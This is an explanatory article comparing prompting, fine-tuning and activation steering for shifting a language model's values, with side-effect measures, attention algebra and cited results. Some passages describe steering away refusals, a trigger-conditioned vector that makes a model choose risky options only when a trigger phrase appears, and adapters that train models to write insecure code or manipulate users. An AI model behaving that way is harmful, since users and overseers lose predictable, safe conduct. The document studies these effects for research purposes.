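# Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering: how their unintended side effects compare

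## Three ways to change a model's values, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its text reflects value judgements. For example, its advice about a job offer gives more or less weight to success, loyalty or safety. Developers can shift these judgements in a finished model in three ways. Prompting, also called in-context conditioning, gives the model text to read without changing the network. Fine-tuning trains the network further, which alters its parameters. Activation steering adds a chosen quantity to the network's internal state while it runs. Each method can also change behaviour unintentionally, and researchers call these changes side effects.

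Suppose a company runs a study assistant for secondary-school pupils, and its staff notice that the advice focuses heavily on marks, prizes and getting ahead of classmates. They want the assistant to give less weight to achievement but otherwise stay the same.

### One aim, three interventions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector, often using the vectors of earlier tokens as well, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token. The numbers that determine what each layer computes are the model's weights, or parameters.

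The easiest option for the company is to write a prompt. A sentence at the start of every conversation might tell the assistant to care little about grades and recognition. Or staff could add a few sample exchanges in which an adviser plays down success, for the model to imitate. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so conversations without the added text are unaffected. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare prompting to changing the starting point on a landscape, fine-tuning to reshaping the landscape, and steering to a push that deflects the path across it. They also note the familiar problem that small changes in a prompt's phrasing, or in the order of its examples, can change the result.

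Fine-tuning needs training data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the company collects inputs together with the answers it wants, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble them. The inputs could be survey statements, such as one about setting high standards and working to meet them, and the wanted answer could be a rating of 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Statements about other values would keep the ratings the model already gave, to prevent those values from changing. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) lowered each of ten values this way in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the original model as the reference point. For the study assistant, the preferred answer would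 be the one that plays down achievement.

SFT and DPO differ in what the model learns from. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which parameters are trained, and works with either method. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which can be stored in a separate file and removed later. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so undoing it requires a saved copy of the old model.

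For activation steering, the staff would write pairs of texts, one endorsing achievement and one playing it down. They would run the model on both, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtract one recording from the other. The average difference over many pairs is a steering vector, a direction that roughly separates the two attitudes inside the network. While the assistant writes, a few lines of code multiply this vector by a number called the steering strength and add the result to the residual stream. A larger number strengthens the effect, and a negative one reverses its direction. Methods differ in where the recordings come from. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a standard method, uses matched multiple-choice prompts that end in opposite answer letters, while others average over whole written responses, as *VIAS* (2026) describes in its survey of such methods. The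 choice of answer letters matters a good deal for measurement.

### What "achievement" means: the Schwartz circle

Researchers need to define achievement and the other values before they can lower the weight a model gives to achievement. Studies of language models often use the definitions of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he identifies ten distinct value orientations that people in all cultures recognise. These values form a circle. The table lists them in order around it, so the last row is next to the first on the circle.

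| Value | What it centres on | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success and competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
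| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Keeping to rules, avoiding offence | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Care for people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Justice, tolerance, care for nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle serve compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement, for example, sits beside Power and across from Benevolence and Universalism. Schwartz (2022) describes people everywhere as experiencing a conflict between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the same continuum into 19 values. The pattern of compatibility and conflict has exceptions. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to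 help software detect values in text, penalises combinations of opposing values without forbidding them, because real texts can express tension or compromise.

Psychologists measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which contains forty short portraits of people. Respondents rate how much they resemble each person from 1 ("Not like me at all") to 6 ("Very much like me"). *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reprints sample portraits, including one of a woman who finds it very important to show her abilities and wants people to admire what she does. Researchers give the same items to a language model and record its ratings.

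The circle complicates the idea of a side effect. If a model's values are related as people's are, lowering Achievement should also lower Power a little and raise Benevolence. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering vectors in *Steering Geometry*. They found that the methods whose vectors best reproduced the circle also had the most human-like spillover, in that raising one value also raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones. These changes are still off-target, since the company asked only for less achievement. But a fall in Power follows from its connection to Achievement, whereas an equal fall in Universalism suggests that the method lowers ratings across the board. An average over the other values hides this difference, so it helps to look at each value separately as well.

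### Target, off-target, breadth and persistence

The target change is the change in the behaviour the intervention is meant to alter. If an intervention targets achievement and the model's mean rating on achievement items falls from 4.8 to 2.3, the target change is a drop of 2.5 points. Every other change in behaviour is off-target, whether or not it is welcome.

Breadth is how many unrelated behaviours change, and by how much, for a given change in the target. Persistence is how much of a change remains in a new conversation, in an unfamiliar context, after further training, or after someone removes the intervention. Ostermann and colleagues use the related terms specificity, for an adaptation's freedom from spillover, and reversibility, for how easily an engineer can undo it. Persistence is broader than reversibility. For example, a prompt is easy to undo, but its effect may fade halfway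 through a long conversation while the text is still in place.

Off-target changes come in four kinds, which call for different tests.

The side effects closest to the intended change are changes in other values. The study assistant might start to rate Security or Self-direction lower too, and advise pupils to drop out of courses they would have been better off finishing.

Changes in safety behaviour affect what the model refuses and whom it treats unfairly. A fine-tuned assistant could answer a dangerous request that the original declined, or decline a harmless one. Tests for these changes count harmful answers and needless refusals, and look for social stereotypes in the model's choices.

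Capability is what the model can do, such as recall facts, solve problems and follow instructions. Two common benchmarks are MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

Fluency is the quality of the language itself. An intervention can make a model repeat phrases, drift into nonsense or fail to stop. Researchers measure fluency by asking a second model to grade the text, or by computing perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary prose.

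*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a broad benchmark of steering methods, groups side effects into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability, so spillover into other values needs a separate test. A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee good results on others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to keep the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, within 3 percentage points. The same settings worsened average results on two tests that weren't used to choose the strengths. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and GSM8K accuracy fell by about 10 points. The GSM8K figure is rough because the test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually.

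### Two measures and a worked example

The simplest measure of spillover is the mean absolute change on non-target items. For $n$ items that have nothing to do with achievement, it is

$$D_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{rating after}_i - \text{rating before}_i\,\right|$$

The absolute value matters because opposite changes would otherwise cancel out. If Power falls by half a point and Benevolence rises by half a point, the plain average of the two changes is zero.

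The second measure divides this number by the target change. The off-target ratio is the amount of spillover per point of intended effect.

Suppose that method A lowers the achievement rating by 2.5 points and moves the other values by 0.25 on average, while method B lowers it by 0.5 and moves the others by 0.1. B has less spillover, but mainly because it changes the achievement rating less; a method that did nothing would have no spillover. Per point of intended change, B moves the other values twice as much as A does: 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20, against 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.10.

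The ratio also has weaknesses. A model that samples its answers gives slightly different ratings each time, and taking absolute values turns that noise into apparent spillover. If two runs of the untouched model already differ by 0.08 on average, most of B's 0.1 could be noise, and its ratio is not very informative about B. The problem is worse when the denominator is small. With a target change of 0.05, the same noise gives a ratio above 1. Yang and colleagues have the same problem with a different ratio, which they report only where the effect in the denominator is large enough. The average also hides whether the change is concentrated in a few values. With nine other values, a mean of 0.25 could be a change of 0.25 points on each, or 2.25 points on Benevolence and none on the rest. And the ratio makes sense only within one kind of side effect at a time, because there is no common unit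 for comparing a point on a value scale with a point on an arithmetic test.

### Why methods need comparing along a curve

Methods A and B were each measured at only one setting, but most methods have many. An engineer can raise the steering strength, train for longer, or word a prompt more forcefully. If B's spillover grew in proportion to its effect, a version of B strong enough to lower achievement by 2.5 points would move the other values by 0.5, twice as much as A. But spillover may not grow in proportion. If it stayed near 0.1 for a while and then rose sharply, B would be far worse than A at that strength. If it climbed early and then leveled off, B could be better. The two original measurements aren't enough to determine which would happen.

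The remedy is to run each method at several strengths and plot its off-target damage against the change it makes in the target value. The resulting efficacy–side-effect curves show how much damage each method does for the same change, and how much each can change the target value within a tolerable amount of damage.

The effect on the target is the natural basis for comparing the methods, because a sentence, a set of training pairs and a vector have no shared unit. Even within steering, a strength of 2 has a different relative size in different models, because the typical length of the residual-stream vector varies with layer and architecture. Raj therefore also reports the added vector's length as a fraction of that typical length. Prompting is harder to compare this way because it has no continuous setting. An experimenter can grade the wording or vary the number of examples, but this gives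 only a few scattered points, whereas steering gives a smooth line.

Raj's study measures how far steering can change a behaviour while the damage stays within a fixed limit. It covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal, in four models and in both directions, for 56 cases in total. For each case, Raj considered only the steering strengths that kept the loss on every protected benchmark within the limit, picked the one that changed the behaviour most, and then tested it on fresh questions.

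| Permitted capability loss | Cases where any steering fitted the budget | Of these, cases that held up on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effect on the target behaviour was stable. Averaged over all the chosen settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and by 0.124 on fresh ones. At the tightest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still moved the behaviour as intended, and the failures were almost entirely in capability. Some of them may be statistical, because Raj counted a setting as safe only if even the pessimistic end of its confidence interval stayed within budget. With about 1,500 questions per benchmark, that test is hard to pass when the budget is 1 point. Still, a comparison that allowed one method to lose 1 point and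 another to lose 3 would mostly reflect the difference in allowances.

### Why questionnaires and open-ended answers can disagree

All of this assumes that the target change can be measured. Multiple-choice questions are popular for this because each answer is a single token that no one has to interpret. But the company cares about what its assistant writes to pupils, and the same intervention can look quite different when measured on that writing.

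Part of the problem is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared two value profiles for each of eight open models. One came from the model's ratings on standard questionnaires, and the other from the probabilities it assigned to ready-made replies to real users' questions, which human raters' judgements had linked to particular values. The average rank correlation was 0.74 between two versions of the questionnaire, but only 0.31 between the longer version and the reply-based profile. The models could usually recognise which value a questionnaire item was about, but could almost never do this for the replies. Song and colleagues infer that models respond to the recognisable wording with socially desirable answers. When they rewrote the items to make the wording less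 obvious, answers to items on the same trait became less consistent, clearly for a personality questionnaire and less decisively for the values one.

The same problem arises when measuring the effects of an intervention. In the same study, prompts that assigned the model a demographic persona, such as an age group or a political leaning, shifted its questionnaire answers in much the same way that values differ between real people in those groups, but the shifts in its reply-based profile did not resemble those differences. An experimenter with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the prompts had worked. The reply-based measure is also limited, because it scores fixed candidate replies rather than text the model writes freely.

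Steering has a more mechanical problem, which is that a vector built from multiple-choice prompts may push the model towards a letter rather than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. On average, the vectors still pushed towards the old letters under all five new assignments. Their effect on the old letters was 3.0 to 4.1 (on a log-likelihood scale), compared with 4.6 under the original assignment, while their effect on the intended meaning was −1.0 to 2.2. However, the vectors followed the meaning on a second set of moral judgements, and often did so in one of the four models.

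The same group took published steering vectors for two Llama 2 chat models and scored them on both multiple choice and written answers. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple choice but none in written answers, while the sycophancy vector produced a clear gain in written answers but none on multiple choice. For hallucination, meaning made-up facts, the two tests agreed. Raj found a different split, in which sycophancy carried over to open-ended answers in the expected order, but hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0-to-4 scale whichever way the vector pushed.

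Degraded fluency could produce a pattern like that last one, though Raj does not establish the cause. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often yields degenerate text, and that a judge model can score nonsense as hallucination even when the steering has failed. The evaluation then counts a side effect as target change, so the off-target ratio improves as the text gets worse.

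Open-ended scoring is therefore not a gold standard. *Value Portrait* (2025), the source of the replies that Song and colleagues used, points out that labelling the values in free text can introduce annotator bias and stereotyped readings. The two formats also agree in some cases. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the simple average-difference vector performed best on most datasets under both. However, the size of each effect could still differ greatly between formats even when they rank the methods the same way.

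The off-target ratio depends on the size of the target change. Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on questionnaire ratings and then tests it with a questionnaire. Training lowered the achievement ratings and held the others in place, so the test shows a large target change, little spillover and an excellent ratio. In written advice to pupils, the target change may be a fraction of that size, and the questionnaire doesn't measure the spillover there.

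## What each method does inside the network

The company that runs the study assistant wants to change the assistant's advice about marks and prizes but not its chemistry explanations. Whether a method can do this depends partly on how its change inside the network varies with the input. Standard steering makes the same change whatever the text, while prompting and fine-tuning make changes whose size depends on the text. This difference could explain why the methods have different side effects. However, it is less clear-cut than the formulas suggest, because several results show that one method can reproduce another, exactly or approximately.

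Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream.

### The three formulas

For steering, let $h$ be a token's residual-stream vector at the chosen layer, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The steered vector is

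$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Standard methods such as CAA apply their vectors in this form, according to *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026). The shift $\alpha v$ doesn't depend on $h$, so it moves a token in a question about exam marks exactly as far, and in the same direction, as a token in a question about boiling points. Engineers choose which tokens to steer, but usually by position, such as every token, only the answer's tokens, or only the last token of the question. The shift is constant only at the point where they add it. Later layers are non-linear, so its effect on the final output can still vary from text to text.

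If one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, turns an input vector $x$ into $Wx$, fine-tuning replaces it with $W + \Delta W$. LoRA restricts $\Delta W$ to the product of two narrow matrices. In the narrowest case, rank one, these are a single column $b$ and a single row $a$, and the layer computes

$$h' = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

where $b$ includes LoRA's constant scaling factor. The dot product $a \cdot x$ is a single number that measures how far the input points along $a$. The output always moves along $b$, but the distance depends on the input. An input perpendicular to $a$ doesn't move at all, and one that points away from $a$ moves backwards. A rank-$r$ adapter adds $r$ terms of this kind, so the direction can vary as well as the distance. Full fine-tuning has no limit on the rank.

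Engineers can also adjust the strength of a weight update. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, multiplied the difference by a number between 0.1 and 2, and added it back. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the multiplier correlated above 0.9 with the model's score on the trained personality trait. Engineers can therefore plot side effects against efficacy for fine-tuning without training a new model for each point.

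Prompting acts through attention. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector, which has nothing to do with human values. The dot product of the current token's query with token $j$'s key gives a score $s_j$, and $e^{s_j}$ is the weight on token $j$. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors $u_j$. Without a prompt, the head sees only the conversation $C$:

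$$o = \frac{1}{Z_C}\sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j} u_j, \qquad Z_C = \sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j}$$

A prompt $P$ adds its own tokens to both sums. Let $Z_P$ be the total weight on the prompt's tokens, and let $p$ be the output the head would give if it could see only the prompt. The two numerators are then $Z_C\,o$ and $Z_P\,p$, so the new output is

$$o' = \frac{Z_C\,o + Z_P\,p}{Z_C + Z_P} = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_C + Z_P}$$

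Here $\lambda$ is the share of attention that the prompt receives. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this for prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial tokens and puts them in front of the text at every layer. The algebra is the same for ordinary words, but from the second layer on, $o$ is no longer the output of an unprompted model, because the prompt has already influenced the conversation tokens after it in earlier layers.

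The prompt changes the head's output by $\lambda(p - o)$. The share $\lambda$ is large when the current token's query matches the prompt's keys and small when it doesn't, but it is never zero, because every exponential is positive. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point with a theorem that no prefix is neutral for a head that passes on any information.

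The formula also implies a limit on what a prompt can do. The prompt multiplies the weight on every conversation token by the same factor, $1-\lambda$, which leaves their ratios unchanged. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes, in Petrov's summary, that added context can bring out or combine skills the model already has but can't teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how much this matters in practice, because trained prefixes altered attention patterns significantly in its experiments. The two papers can both be right, because a prefix that takes most of the attention changes the absolute weights a great deal without changing their ratios, and deeper layers receive altered inputs. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* also notes that $\lambda$ tends to be larger when the prefix is longer relative to the input.

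### A worked example

Suppose vectors have only two coordinates. The first measures how much a text concerns achievement, and the second measures how much it concerns chemistry. A question about exam marks has the vector (2, 1), and a chemistry question has (0.4, 2). The aim is to lower the first coordinate of the exam question by 1 without changing the chemistry question's vector.

The steering vector is (−1, 0), with a strength of 1. The rank-one adapter has $b$ = (−1, 0) and $a$ = (0.5, 0), and the original matrix $W$ leaves vectors unchanged. The dot product $a \cdot x$ is 1 for the exam question and 0.2 for the chemistry question.

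For the prompt, suppose that an unprompted head returns the question's own vector and that the prompt alone would make it return $p$ = (0, 1). Each question's own score is 2, and the prompt's score equals the question's first coordinate. The prompt's share is then $e^2/(e^2+e^2) = 0.5$ for the exam question and $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4}+e^2) \approx 0.17$ for the chemistry question.

| Method | Exam question, from (2, 1) | Distance moved | Chemistry question, from (0.4, 2) | Distance moved |
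|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (−0.6, 2) | 1.00 |
| Rank-one LoRA | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (0.2, 2) | 0.20 |
| Prompt | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (0.33, 1.83) | 0.18 |

All three methods have the same effect on the exam question, but steering moves the chemistry question about five times as far as the others do. The prompt also moves the chemistry question in a different direction, mostly along its chemistry coordinate, because a prompt pulls each output towards $p$.

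These results depend on the gates responding to the right features of the input. If training had produced $a$ = (0.25, 0.5), the adapter would still move the exam question by 1, but it would move the chemistry question by 1.1. If the prompt's score were 2 for every question, the prompt would take half the attention each time and move the chemistry question by 0.54. A method whose effect depends on the input can therefore be selective, but isn't always. Distance is only a rough guide to behaviour, since later layers may amplify a small shift or be barely affected by a large one.

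### Prompts as weight updates

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt's effect on a token is equivalent to a change in the weights. Let $z$ be the attention output for one token without the prompt, and $\delta$ the change that the prompt makes to it. The MLP's first step multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, so with the prompt it computes $W(z + \delta)$. The smallest weight change that gives the same result without the prompt is

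$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,z^{\top}}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

As long as $z$ isn't zero, the update satisfies $\Delta W z = W\delta$ exactly, as required. It has the rank-one form $b(a \cdot x)$, with $b = W\delta$ and $a = z/\lVert z\rVert^2$, so it doesn't change the output for inputs perpendicular to $z$. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries $\delta$ past the MLP, so the full version also needs an added vector. Dherin and colleagues note that this vector resembles a steering vector.

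Because $z$ and $\delta$ differ from token to token, every token needs its own update. If an engineer computed the update for one token and left it in place, another token with attention output $z_2$ would receive a change of $W\delta\,(z \cdot z_2)/\lVert z\rVert^2$. This change depends on how much $z_2$ overlaps with $z$, whereas the prompt would have produced a change specific to the second token. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a prompt and a permanent weight update to have the same side effects.

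The update is only mathematically equivalent to what the model computes. The model never computes the update itself, so the result also doesn't show that the model trains itself while it reads. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the growing sequence of updates as steps of gradient descent, the procedure used in training, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be written that way. The comparison with training is more informative in a simplified model with linear attention and specially chosen weights, where the prompt's examples have exactly the same effect as one training step on those examples.

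The original proof covered a simpler architecture than those of current models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended it to other token positions and layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covered the designs of model families such as Gemma and Llama. In a Gemma layer, the prompt has the same effect as a rank-one change to each of two MLP matrices plus a change to a scaling vector. The proof then moves up the network one layer at a time, and each layer's update reproduces the output that the next layer would receive if the prompt were present.

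Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 by asking for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the updated model gave almost the same probabilities as the original model did with it. This confirms the algebra but doesn't produce a reusable fine-tuned model, because they recomputed the weights for every new token, and each update incorporated the text generated so far as well as the prompt. The method is also numerically unstable at low precision, and infinitely many other updates would give the same output.

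In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the separate updates for each token with one vector and one matrix for all tokens. They ran Gemma 3 1B on example texts with and without an instruction and compared the attention outputs at each layer. The best single vector, by least squared error, is the average of the $\delta$s. This supports the common practice of building steering vectors from average differences, but it doesn't prove that a constant vector approximates the prompt's effect well. The best matrix comes closest to turning each $z$ into its own $W\delta$, so its effect still depends partly on the input.

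The quality of the approximation varied with the task:

| Instruction | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the fixed update instead |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

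Dictionary performance fell much further when the questions were worded differently from the examples used to compute the update. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on particular prompt structures. The model recomputes a prompt's effect for each token, so the effect adjusts to new wording, whereas a fixed update contains only what it retained from the examples.

### Weight updates as activation shifts

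Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) go in the opposite direction in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* and rewrite fine-tuning as steering. They compare a small change to an MLP's weights with a small change to its input. To a first approximation, which ignores squares and products of these changes, the two have matching effects except for one term, which comes from changes to the MLP's final matrix. Steering can reproduce this term only if it is applied after the MLP. They recommend steering later still, once the layer has added the MLP's output to the residual stream, so that the intervention also covers attention's contribution.

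On average across tasks and models, their version came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters. This is good evidence that changes to activations can do much of what changes to weights do. The shift in this method is a trained function of $h$, so it varies with the input as a LoRA update does, and the result therefore isn't evidence about fixed vectors.

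Adila and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning and steering aren't fully interchangeable. In a simplified layer, the output is $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ comes from the residual stream and $F(x)$ is the features the MLP computes. Fine-tuning $W_2$ changes the contribution of $F(x)$ but not $x$. A linear steering function applied afterwards acts on the sum, so it can't treat the two parts separately. When Adila and colleagues trained both methods together and forced them to learn different directions, accuracy rose by up to 3.8% over either method alone.

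Kunda and colleagues do derive fixed vectors from fine-tuning. They multiply a LoRA update by a strength $s$ and ask how the residual stream changes as $s$ rises from zero:

$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

The second term resembles steering, except that the derivative still depends on the input $x$. Kunda and colleagues remove this dependence by averaging the derivative over a dataset. The resulting vector is inexact because the linear approximation ignores curvature, with an error bound that grows with the square of the strength, and because averaging discards variation between inputs. The second source of error matters more for side effects, because this variation allows an adapter to treat exam questions and chemistry questions differently.

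How much the variation matters in practice depends on how strongly real adapters use it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks whose lessons generalise unexpectedly. For example, a model trained to pick risky options will also describe itself as risk-seeking. They put a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors lay along the same line, even when the two vectors came from different texts.

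An adapter like this acts much like a steering vector and affects texts unrelated to its training. But the comparison used the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length and sign, so the adapter could still have added more of the vector on some tokens than on others, as in the formula $b(a \cdot x)$. When Wang and colleagues extracted a single direction and used it for ordinary steering, it matched the adapter in the early layers on a task about an unnamed mathematical function. However, its results varied more and it generalised less well, so it recovers only part of what the fine-tuning did.

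In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used rank-one adapters to train models to make risky choices, write insecure code or manipulate a conversation partner into using a target word. They then asked the models about these habits. The insecure-code model described its habit correctly in 85% of answers. The figure was 76% with a fixed vector extracted from the adapter and 87% with a fixed vector trained from scratch. A constant push therefore worked almost as well as one that varied with the input. This result is more informative than finding a single direction, because a rank-one adapter can only push along one direction, $b$.

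That test covered only the target behaviour. Two interventions can produce the same answers to questions about a trained habit and still differ elsewhere. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) has the same limitation. Its trained steering vectors came close to full fine-tuning on most combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. None of these results shows that a vector which recovers a fine-tuned behaviour also has the same side effects as fine-tuning.

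Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed change can produce conditional behaviour, which complicates the contrast between fixed and gated changes. They trained one vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The code added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, yet the model behaved as intended on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's query so that the token later attends to the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

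### Steering that imitates prompting

If a prompt's effect varies between tokens, a steering method could copy that variation. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They generated answers with a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy, then ran the model on the same answers without the prompt. The difference in activations is the shift that the prompt produced at each token. This would be equivalent to ordinary steering if all the shifts lay along one direction and had the same size. But the sizes clearly differed in Llama-3.2-3B, where the prompt shifted some tokens strongly and others hardly at all.

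Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the constant strength with one that the model's own activations determine:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,v, \qquad g(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + c)$$

The vector $w$ and the number $c$ are trained together with $v$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. When $w \cdot h + c$ is negative, the token is not steered. This method closely resembles the rank-one adapter, because both move the output along a single direction by an amount that depends on a dot product with the input.

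Before the comparison, each method's strength was adjusted until its text was as coherent as prompted text. The scores below are averages over three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
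| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The gate made single-layer steering more effective on all three models but made little difference with steering in every layer. A likely reason is that the network redistributes a constant shift by itself. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's activations were from the prompted ones. Single-layer methods' activations were further away than an unsteered model's in the layer where the methods intervened, but closer a few layers later. This makes it less likely that a constant shift has constant effects.

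The one-direction assumption also fails in some cases. For several formatting instructions, training barely reduced the distance to the prompted activations, which suggests that a shift along one direction can't reproduce those prompts, no matter how its strength varies. The coherence scores measure fluency, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gate also protects unrelated behaviour.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) connects the two methods differently. It shows that in a single attention head, under a mild condition, changing an existing token can have the same effect as adding a new one. Suppose the head puts weight $w_t$ on the last token of the question and would put weight $w_p$ on an added prompt token. Steering must then give the existing token a weight of $w_t + w_p$ and a value vector equal to the weighted average of the two tokens' value vectors. This is possible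 if some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing the information it passes on.

The match is exact for one current token and for others with suitably similar queries. For the remaining tokens, the error bound grows in proportion to their distance from that set. Longer prompts and more steered tokens add constraints, and in OLMo 3 7B they generally made the match worse. The theorem covers one layer at a time and holds the rest of the network fixed, so it doesn't prove that steering and prompting are equivalent in a full model during free generation.

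Zhu and Zhu therefore propose prefix steering, which adds the vector only to the last token of the question, or to the first few tokens starting there. The intervention affects later tokens only through their attention to the steered tokens and to the text that followed from them. Attention thus gates the constant shift's effect on the rest of the answer, as it does for a prompt, but the shift still applies to every question, whatever the subject. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* similarly trains vectors for use on prompt tokens only, because steering the whole sequence can harm the quality of the text.

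### What this predicts about side effects

The formulas suggest at least one way that steering's constant shift could cause side effects. If steering changes the current token's query by $\alpha q_v$, then, leaving aside normalisation, the ratio of its attention to two earlier tokens with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ changes by a factor of $e^{\alpha q_v \cdot (k_1 - k_2)}$. A prompt doesn't change this ratio within a head. Steering can therefore draw attention away from a token that the answer needs, such as a number in an arithmetic problem, and the factor grows or shrinks exponentially with the steering strength. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that this rerouting of attention is a primary cause of steering's damage to reasoning and retrieval. The disturbance also builds up over a conversation because, according to *Improving Activation Steering*, the model stores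 the altered states of steered tokens and reuses them in later turns.

The predictions below follow from the formulas and still need testing against the evidence on side effects.

- **Steering:** A constant vector should affect unrelated questions more than a gated version of the same vector, when both change the target by the same amount. Its side effects should also increase with the number of steered tokens. The triggered vector of Wang and colleagues is a warning that individual vectors may be exceptions.
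- **Fine-tuning:** Breadth should depend on the training data. If every example calls for less emphasis on achievement, a constant shift fits the data as well as a selective one, and training has no reason to find a selective $a$. Examples that keep other answers unchanged, like those Nie and colleagues included for the other values, should make the update narrower.
- **Prompting:** Unrelated answers should change least where the prompt receives the smallest share of attention. As a conversation grows, $Z_C$ grows with it, so the intended effect and the side effects should weaken together unless the model keeps attending strongly to the prompt.

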